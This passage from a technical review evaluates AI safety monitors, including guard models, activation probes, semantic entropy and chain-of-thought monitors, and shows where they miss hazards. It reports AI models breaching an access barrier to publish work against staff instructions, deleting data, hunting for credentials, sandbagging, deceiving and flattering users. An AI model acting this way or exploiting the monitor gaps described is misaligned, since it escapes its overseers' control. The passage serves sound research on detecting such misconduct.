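The mean and attention probes did well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, as the dilution in the invented example suggests. The moving average caught the long attacks but produced many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

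Kramár and colleagues chose a design that combines two of these methods. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduced the proportion of long attacks that the probe missed to 3%, with few false alarms, even though the probe was not trained on long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training it on short ones.

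The new design still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. It also missed 42% of the attacks that another language model had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of those. The uncertainty was too large for the researchers to tell which of their top designs was best. They chose each threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer with different priorities would get different figures from the same probes. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini services.

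Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer one broad probe to many narrow ones, because a hundred attention probes on Llama 3.3 70B would still need only about a ten-thousandth as many operations as a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The need for labelled data is a greater obstacle to building many probes. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attacks for the Gemini probes, and a developer would need similar help for every other hazard. McKenzie and colleagues add that developers have to decide in advance what to monitor, so they won't have a probe for a hazard they overlooked.

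### Recall on the requests that a model answers

Evaluations of harm scores usually count every harmful request equally, but flagging a request helps only if the model would otherwise have answered it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately for harmful requests the model refused and those it answered.

The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each one at three levels of explicitness, and other models and two people checked that the meaning had not changed. Karne then sampled eight replies to each version from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied.

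Gemma answered 2% of the most explicit versions, 11% of the middle ones and 53% of the least explicit. It refused 344 requests in their most explicit form but answered them in a less explicit one. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

The study tested seven monitors, setting each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. Four were guard models and two were probes. The seventh was Latent Guard, which is based on Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. It checks whether the activations at the end of a request are closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. The table gives the results for the least explicit versions.

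| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

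Every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered. For the linear probe, the percentages imply about 206 alarms on refused requests and 71 on answered ones, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms on harmful requests were for requests the model refused anyway. Both probes had a higher AUROC than Qwen3Guard but caught fewer of the harmful requests that the model answered.

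The gap varies greatly between monitors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges requests against a written policy, had almost no gap on these versions, but its ratio rose to 2.0 on the middle ones. When Karne repeated the comparison with another model, Qwen3-32B, the four guard models had ratios of 1.0 to 3.4 on the least explicit versions.

When Karne sorted the requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the guard models, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category. Among the named categories, it ranged from 1.18 for cyber-attacks to 1.88 for misinformation, and it was 1.13 for a small remainder. This partly addresses the objection that the model answers milder requests, which monitors can reasonably ignore. If that explained the gap, the gap should mostly disappear within each category. However, severity could still vary within a category.

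The breakdown also shows that Llama Guard 3 may miss a whole class of requests. It caught none of the roughly 21 cyber requests that Gemma answered in their least explicit form. With so few cases, its true recall on such requests could be as high as 16%, but its overall figures don't reveal recall this low. It flagged 94% of the most explicit versions across all kinds of harm.

### Explicit wording as a common cause

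Comparing versions of the same request gives stronger evidence because it holds the harm constant. As the wording became more explicit, the guard models flagged more requests and Gemma refused more. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the least explicit versions and 94% of the most explicit, while Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%. Explicit wording therefore seems to cause both flags and refusals, making them agree even though it isn't the hazard either is meant to detect.

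Karne found the same pattern inside the models. Gemma's internal signal of harmfulness was much weaker for the requests it answered than for those it refused, and the signal fell when the wording became less explicit. Latent Guard's threshold was between the average signals of the two groups, so Latent Guard repeated the model's mistakes.

To test whether explicitness alone could change Qwen3Guard's verdict, Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activations for the least and most explicit versions. Adding this difference to the guard's activations for answered requests, without changing the text, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

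The last result is hard to explain if Qwen3Guard responds only to harm. The guard may still respond partly to harm, since its normal verdicts separate most harmful requests from ordinary ones. Karne altered only one guard model's activations in this way and treats the result as consistent with the explanation rather than as proof.

### Retraining a guard model

Different training data might correct a guard model that has learned to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard with 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their least explicit form. The table shows recall on those 105 and false-alarm rates on three kinds of harmless prompt. Karne reset the threshold after each round of training to keep the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts near 1%.

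| Training data | Recall, answered requests | False alarms: ordinary | False alarms: indirect wording | False alarms: alarming words | Recall, 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, all three versions | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three versions | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
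| The same, with extra harmless examples and a penalty | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly. In its training data, indirect wording had appeared only in harmful requests, so it had learned a new shortcut. Adding three versions of harmless requests removed most of these false alarms but lowered recall by nine points.

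The retrained guard also flagged more harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. It flagged 9.4% of them, compared with 0.4% for the original guard. Karne halved the retrained guard's rate by adding harmless examples with alarming vocabulary and penalising the guard for changing its scores on harmless text, but the rate was still twelve times the original.

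Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the obvious remedy, did not work well. Karne took 1,350 such prompts from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench. Training the guard on them alongside the harmful requests in their original wording reduced recall on the answered requests from 42% to under 4%. The OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect, and the guard apparently learned to treat indirect requests as safe.

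The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates what a developer would gain in practice. The same language model wrote the training and test versions to the same instructions, so the guard was tested on a style it had been trained on. The increase from 44% to 55% on 24 benchmarks from other sources is a better guide, and it is still a real improvement because the guard was not trained on any of them.

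### Scores that follow the model's own refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations just before it replies mainly reflect whether it will refuse. A probe trained on these activations to recognise harmful requests could therefore learn to predict refusal instead. It would look accurate on most benchmarks, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests, but it would miss harmful requests that the model was willing to answer.

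In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested for this in 15 open models. They built 38 readers, which are probes and similar monitors that differ in their formula, training data and the point at which they read the activations. Some read at the end of the user's request and others just before the reply. For comparison, they also trained classifiers that use only the text, including a word-frequency classifier that counts words and pairs of words.

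On requests similar to the training examples, nearly every method was almost perfect, and even the word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The researchers therefore tested the methods on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts whose wording suggested the wrong label. They also treated each model's refusals as a monitor, and set every other monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as that model had refused, typically about 24 of the 536 (4.5%).

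| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Classifier based on sentence meaning | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 0.78 | 44% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard ranked prompts less well than the word-frequency classifier. The linear probe did better, but no better overall than a text classifier trained on the same examples. The probe's one clear advantage was that persuasive framing affected its rankings less, but this took 2,000 training examples of each kind. A model's activations at this point therefore gave little information about harm beyond what was available from the text.

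Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful prompts across the 15 models, compared with 32% for refusal. Comparing the two within each model gives a smaller median gain of 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard did clearly better in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

To find out what produced the gain, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on those requests, and π_BA the same for B. They calculated

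Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores were the same judgement of the request, they could not predict which model would refuse. Because B answered exactly the requests that A refused, a score that was right about A 70% of the time would be right about B only 30% of the time, and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each score follows its own model's decision.

Readers at the end of the request had values of 0.05 to 0.15. Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, had a value of 0.42, close to the 0.49 for a direct estimate of the probability that the model would begin its reply with a refusal. Across all 38 readers, those with values of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did, while those with values of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more.

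Training on more examples of harm also made some probes worse. With 100 examples of each kind, a linear probe applied just before the reply beat refusal by 8.2 points. With 2,000, it scored 2.5 points below refusal and followed the model's decision less closely. A probe that was detecting harm should have improved with more examples. This is good evidence that the useful signal just before the reply is mostly the decision to refuse.

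Some of the apparent gain also came from how the researchers identified refusals. They searched each reply for set phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. They audited the replies to 135 harmful prompts, all of which the search had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals without a listed phrase. So the monitor often caught prompts that the model had already handled safely. Better labels would raise the 32% for refusal and could shrink the gain further.

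These results cover open models with up to 32 billion parameters and fairly simple probes at two positions. A more complex probe that reads the whole request might find an independent signal they missed. But a developer who reads activations just before the reply should expect a forecast of whether the model will refuse. The developer can use that forecast to save computation, but not to check whether the refusal decision was right.

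A separate guard model is a more independent check because it has no access to the model's decision to refuse or answer. In this study, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts than refusal did, but it still flagged refused prompts about four times as often as answered ones. Although the two models are trained separately, both rely on a prompt's wording. Hazard classes in which harmful requests sound ordinary are therefore the most at risk of being missed, because both models are likely to let those requests through.

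## Signals of a model's own errors and misconduct

A harm score is based on what the user asks for, so it gives little warning when an innocent question gets a false answer, or when an AI agent asked to fix a bug deletes someone's data. To catch these hazards, developers use proxies taken from the model's own behaviour, such as how much its answers vary or what it writes while working on a problem.

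### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect confabulations, its term for false answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may answer differently next time. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

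The common cause of confabulations is missing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned an answer tends to spread its guesses over several possibilities, whether the subject is medicine, history or arithmetic. Semantic entropy measures that spread in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
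3. The entropy of the groups is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

If the ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30, the maximum, if they all had different meanings. Without the grouping step, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as disagreement.

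Grouping answers by meaning also causes some false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a probe trained on labelled answers. The probe did worse on kinds of question that were not in its training data, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no labelled examples. The figures are poor estimates for current systems because the models are now several generations old and the researchers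 withheld background passages to make errors more common.

### Errors that a model repeats

Ten identical wrong answers also give an entropy of 0. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, and the low semantic entropy will then make the answer look safe. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from the scope of their method, along with systematic failures of reasoning and cases where training has led a model to mislead its users.

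The monitor therefore misses consistent errors, and may even do worse than chance on them. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, as in the BSkyB example, so a repeated error can score lower than a typical correct answer.

The pooled AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 for arbitrary errors and 0.40 for consistent ones. If 78% of errors are arbitrary, the pooled figure is 0.79, the same as the published average. If only 40% are arbitrary, it falls to 0.60, even though the monitor detects each kind of error as well as before.

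Progress in AI may be causing such a shift. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became more common. All four types of detector tested performed poorly on consistent errors. Adding information from a second model's internal state helped considerably in three model families, because different models often repeat different mistakes. This presumably helps less with misconceptions that both models learned from the same text.

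Long answers need a further step, because a single passage can contain both true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

An entropy score can miss an error if it leaves out the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that compares a claim with 25 fresh replies, labels each reply as supporting, contradicting or neutral, and computes the entropy of the labels. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 replies contradict the claim or all 25 support it, so this version could miss a slip that the model would almost never repeat. Farquhar and colleagues' version includes the original claim, so a claim that disagreed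 with three matching answers would have an entropy of 0.56.

### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

Measuring semantic entropy by generating ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which estimate it from a model's activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way to reduce compute while maintaining detection quality. But a probe trained to reproduce semantic entropy is trained to give consistent errors a score of 0, so it misses them too.

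Another approach detects hallucinations from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes a single answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) computes the entropy at each token and examines the whole distribution of these values, since an average can hide a few very uncertain tokens. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate several answers.

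The paper also proves that the chance of detecting a hallucination approaches certainty as answers get longer. This holds only if false answers differ from true ones in their token entropies. But a model might state a thoroughly learned misconception with no more uncertainty than a fact, however long the answer.

### One axis for deception and sycophancy

Uncertainty is also a poor signal of deception, because a model may deceive a user about something it can answer correctly. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for an internal signal that covers both deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of honesty).

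This approach assumes that a language model, having learned from text by many kinds of author, writes each reply as some character, or persona, would. A persona that hides bad news in a business report might also flatter a user about a weak plan. If so, the persona causes both kinds of misconduct, and a probe could detect the persona directly.

To find the signal, the researchers had small Llama models answer questions as various personas, including deceptive ones such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and honest ones such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The researchers averaged each model's activations for each persona, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the personas varied most. The main direction separated harmful personas from harmless ones, which proves little on its own because the researchers had chosen the personas as opposites.

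Mahadik and Skapars ran a better test by checking whether these directions helped with unfamiliar data. They used ten datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy. They reduced each reply to its positions along the top three directions, trained a probe on those three numbers from one dataset, and tested it on the others. For most pairs of datasets, this probe did better than one trained on the full activations. It sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, probably because the three numbers leave out details that are useful only within that dataset.

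The researchers also built a unified axis from 13 harmful and 12 harmless personas, covering deception and sycophancy. It improved transfer for many pairs of datasets, including from one behaviour to the other, and helped most where ordinary probes had transferred badly. This is decent evidence that the two hazards share an internal signal.

The sycophancy datasets, however, split into two clusters. Ordinary probes worked well within each cluster but poorly across them, so a developer who tested a sycophancy monitor on one cluster could overestimate its recall on the other. The sycophancy test sets contained only 22 to 40 examples. With 40, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.15. The study also covered only two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters. Mahadik and Skapars accept that the clusters could be an artefact of how they built the axis.

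### Asking a model about its own conduct

If the same persona produced both a model's misconduct and its self-description, a developer could detect misalignment by asking the model about it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this idea on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on bad examples from a narrow domain.

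Researchers trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different set of bad examples, and asked each version 350 questions. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked which it resembled more. The last column counts a question if another language model judged at least one of ten replies to be harmful.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful reply |
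|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Used as a monitor, the choice between descriptions catches three of the six misaligned models and misses the other three completely, including the one with the most harmful replies. Weckauff and colleagues found the same split when they showed each model one of its own replies beside an alternative. The model trained on risky financial advice picked out its own highly harmful replies 99% of the time, while the model trained on insecure code did so 14% of the time.

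A graded self-assessment was more informative. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that chose the aligned description still scored 0.28 to 0.41, while the original model scored 0.04. A threshold of 0.2 would have flagged all three. The false-alarm rate at that threshold is unknown because the comparison included no models trained on harmless new data.

The models' activations may be a better guide than their self-reports. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found one direction in the activations for harmful behaviour and another, nearly at right angles to it, for self-assessment. This explains how a model's self-assessment can stay close to normal while its behaviour becomes much worse. A classifier trained on either signal in one model also worked well in the others, which supports the idea that different routes to emergent misalignment share an internal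 signal of harmful behaviour.

### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a series of working notes, before they answer or act. The notes can use ordinary language to mention deception, cheating on a test or an unauthorised shortcut, so one monitor can look for many kinds of misconduct without a separate probe for each. This works only if the notes contain the relevant evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) introduced a suite of tests for whether they do. In each test, a second language model reads the notes and answers a question about the first model's behaviour.

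| Type of test | Set-up | What the monitor must find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | The problem has only a few possible solutions, such as proofs that need a particular theorem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | The result itself reveals what the model did, as when code for an impossible task passes its tests | Evidence of that behaviour, here cheating |

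The score for each test is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Intervention tests are the easiest to produce in large numbers, but their results are hard to interpret. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for this by dividing the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by the minimum share that the hint must have caused.

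Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and 80 of 100 with one. If the hint never turned the model away from that answer, it caused 50 of the 80 (62.5%). A monitor that attributes 40 of the 80 (50%) to the hint then scores 50% / 62.5% = 0.8. But those 40 could include all 30 answers the model would have given anyway and only 10 that the hint caused, so the monitor's true recall could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

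Process tests measure whether the notes accurately record the work, but they involve no wrongdoing. Outcome tests are closest to the hazard, but they need the model to misbehave. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used Guan and colleagues' suite to compare two Google models. They found the models about equally monitorable on the usable intervention and process tests. They excluded five intervention datasets because at least one of the models barely responded to the intervention. They had no outcome result because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public outcome dataset. The two models may therefore differ in how well their notes reveal misconduct.

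### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies an extended version of the suite to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared three monitors that differed in how much of the model's work they could read.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
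| Reasoning, actions and answers | Lower at most lengths of output |

For both models, the monitors generally did better when the notes were longer, and monitors that could read the notes did much better than one that saw only actions. Astra scored lower mostly because it wrote less. At medium reasoning effort, its notes were much shorter than Sol's and more often nearly empty, and its scores were lower on almost every test.

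The averages combine tests with very different results. When OpenAI compared longer notes of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared on impossible coding tasks and on health questions with missing evidence. It remained for destructive actions and for health questions that included a patient's opinion. In the questions with a patient's opinion, the opinion affected Astra's answers, but its notes contained what looked like an independent reason for them. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so reading the answers too could recover some of the evidence missing from the notes.

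Some differences in Astra's favour were not real improvements. On a test of whether the model asks for permission before acting, OpenAI found that most of the monitor's apparent misses came from flaws in the test rather than hidden reasoning. In some cases, the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor could not see. OpenAI also reported outcome tests with as few as three positive cases. With three cases, recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so results for individual hazards need much larger samples.

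Lower monitorability doesn't mean Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Serious misconduct here means actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

These counts come from a monitor, so they depend on its recall as well as on the model's conduct. If false alarms were negligible and both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's recall would have to be 53% lower for Astra than for the other model to produce the whole difference. That seems unlikely because many serious actions are visible without the notes, but a smaller drop in recall could explain part of the difference.

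The mix of misconduct also changed, which the total doesn't show. The share of tasks with less serious flags fell from 19.5% to 13.6%, with decreases in categories such as deception and concealed uncertainty. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent.

### Misconduct that needs no written reasoning

A monitor of written reasoning relies on evidence in a model's notes, which the model may not need to write down. A model probably needs many notes to plan a long fraud, but it can delete a folder with one command. The formula from water testing applies here, with evidence in the notes as the common cause. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of cases where the notes contain evidence and 2% of cases where they don't.

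| Type of misconduct | Cases with evidence in the notes | Class recall |
|---|---|---|
| Needs long planning | 95% | 86% |
| Takes one quick action | 20% | 20% |

As with the pathogens that grow in plumbing, a more sensitive monitor would barely raise recall for quick actions.

More capable models may move hazards from the top row of this table to the bottom one. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from writing notes. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting without reasoning, but Astra sometimes writes almost nothing even when allowed to reason.

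Models that don't write strictly from left to right create a related problem. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues gave it a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones and told it to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model often generated the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, then replaced it. The finished text therefore omitted a step that the answer depended on, although a monitor with access to the intermediate drafts could have read it.

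When a model's written reasoning is empty, a monitor has only the actions and the final answer. OpenAI expects these to be enough to detect many highly destructive actions. They are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a bad result looks the same whether the model was unable or unwilling to do better. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which could in principle detect such misconduct without written reasoning.

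### Harm spread over a sequence of actions

Some harm isn't apparent from any single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. In one case, staff told the model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for submitting results to GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that blocked outside access, then posted its work publicly.

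OpenAI had relied largely on controls that approve or block one action at a time. It concluded that each step of a run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

A sequence of actions can contain much more information than a single action. In the earlier example of stolen customer records, suppose that 20% of harmless runs open customer records, 10% compress files and 5% upload an archive, and that every theft involves all three. An alarm on uploads alone would catch every theft but also flag 5% of harmless runs. An alarm on the combination would also catch every theft, and if the three steps are independent in harmless runs, it would flag only 0.1% of those runs, or 50 times fewer.

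In practice the steps are not independent, because an ordinary backup involves all three. A monitor can tell a backup from a theft only if it also has access to the user's request. The experiment posted to GitHub is similar, since publishing code is normal unless someone has said not to.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it unfolds. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, and it can pause the session so the user can inspect the work. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, which addresses one cause of the problem.

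To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop and failed only because the command timed out. How severe that was depends on what else was running.

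The replay is encouraging but weak evidence about recall. OpenAI published no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misconduct. The situations came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so the test provides little evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody had noticed. The false-alarm rate is unknown too, although OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often. By September 2026, OpenAI had extended similar monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company.

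## Testing a proxy on each hazard class

To measure how often a monitor misses each class of hazard, a developer needs enough labelled cases from each and a separate result for each class. A replay of known incidents, like the one OpenAI ran, cannot show these miss rates.

### How pooled recall hides a missed class

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 hazardous cases from three classes, and its recall for each class is the same as in the earlier calculation for three kinds of waterborne pathogen. Suppose also that each case in class C does 100 times as much harm as a case in either of the other classes.

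| Class | Cases | Recall | Cases missed | Harm per case | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 93.1% | 62.1 | 1 | 62 |
| B | 90 | 57.4% | 38.3 | 1 | 38 |
| C | 10 | 5.7% | 9.4 | 100 | 943 |
| All | 1,000 | 89.0% | 109.9 | – | 1,043 of 1,990 |

Pooled recall is 89%, but the monitor misses 52% of the harm. Class C barely affects pooled recall, which would be 89% if the monitor caught none of the ten class C cases and 90% if it caught all of them.

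The weight of 100 is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. With a weight of 10 the monitor misses 18% of the harm, and with a weight of 1,000 it misses 87%. Developers who can't agree on weights can still publish the recall for each class, so readers can apply their own. Most safety benchmarks don't consider severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or only on pass rates, 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for the levels.

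The mix of cases in a test also differs from the mix in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Their printed results for the last two rows do not follow from the formula, so the table gives recalculated values.

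| Class | Requests per million | Refusal rate | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 500 | 97.8% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 95.1% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 80.6% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 84.8% | 9,014 |

On these figures, an answered self-harm request would have to do about 800 times as much harm as an answered sexual one for the two classes to contribute equally to total harm. This estimate is rough because benchmark prompts are often more blatant than real requests, and a model may refuse the two at different rates.

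### Why a high AUROC can hide low recall

AUROC equals the average recall over every possible false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. A developer who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless requests uses only the first hundredth of that range. A monitor that caught nothing at false-alarm rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens genetic designs produced with AI agents. On a test set of 200 sequences, half of them harmless, the system had an AUROC of 0.992. When it flagged at most one of the 100 harmless sequences, it caught 63% of the hazardous ones. It caught all of them at a false-alarm rate of 12%, which would be far too high for most services. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

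### A validation procedure

A developer can look for missed classes before relying on a proxy by working through six steps:

1. List the hazard classes that the proxy is supposed to cover, along with those it isn't.
2. For each class, write down the causal link that should make the proxy respond.
3. Choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on harmless traffic like that of the deployed system.
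4. At that threshold, measure recall in each class, with confidence bounds.
5. Test the monitor on classes left out of its training.
6. Compare it with a trivial baseline, such as a list of alarming words.

Broad hazard classes are a poor starting point for testing, because the same harm can leave different traces depending on who is behind it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, uses a narrower unit called a threat profile, which combines the malicious task, the person or group attempting it, how they would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm. For example, a criminal gang and a government might both use a model to find software flaws, but in such different ways that a monitor could catch one and miss the other.

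Writing down the causal link between a proxy and a hazard sometimes shows whether the proxy can detect that hazard without a test, as with harm scores and false medical claims. In other cases, the link shows which test cases are needed. If a monitor relies on people revealing their intentions to catch weapons requests, the test must include people who conceal them.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 542 biology prompts, written partly for this purpose by fifteen specialists with PhDs. The prompts range from explicit requests to indirect questions inside research scenarios, so a model can't do well just by reacting to words such as "weaponization". BioTIER tests whether models refuse, but a developer could run the same prompts through a monitor. As Karne's results showed, the monitor's recall needs to be measured separately on requests that the model would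 answer.

### Harmless traffic, left-out classes and baselines

Evaluators have to measure the false-alarm rate on the kind of traffic the monitor will handle. Suppose a threshold gives 1% false alarms on general conversation but 15% on microbiology questions. On a service where a tenth of requests concern microbiology, the overall rate will be 2.4%, and most false alarms will fall on people asking about microbiology. BioTIER includes 144 harmless biology prompts, some deliberately close to the boundary of what is dangerous. They help find this kind of problem, but they can't replace a sample of real traffic, in which such questions are much rarer.

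Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples, but these are easy to collect. With 10,000 of them, a measured rate of 1% has a margin of error of about ±0.2 percentage points.

Leaving a class out of training gives some idea of how a monitor would handle a hazard that nobody had anticipated. The developer of a probe that covers twelve classes trains it on eleven, tests it on the twelfth, and repeats this for each class. If recall on cyber-attacks falls only from 90% to 85% when the training data contain no cyber-attacks, the probe is probably detecting something that the hazards share. If recall falls to 5%, the probe has learned each class separately and will probably miss a new one.

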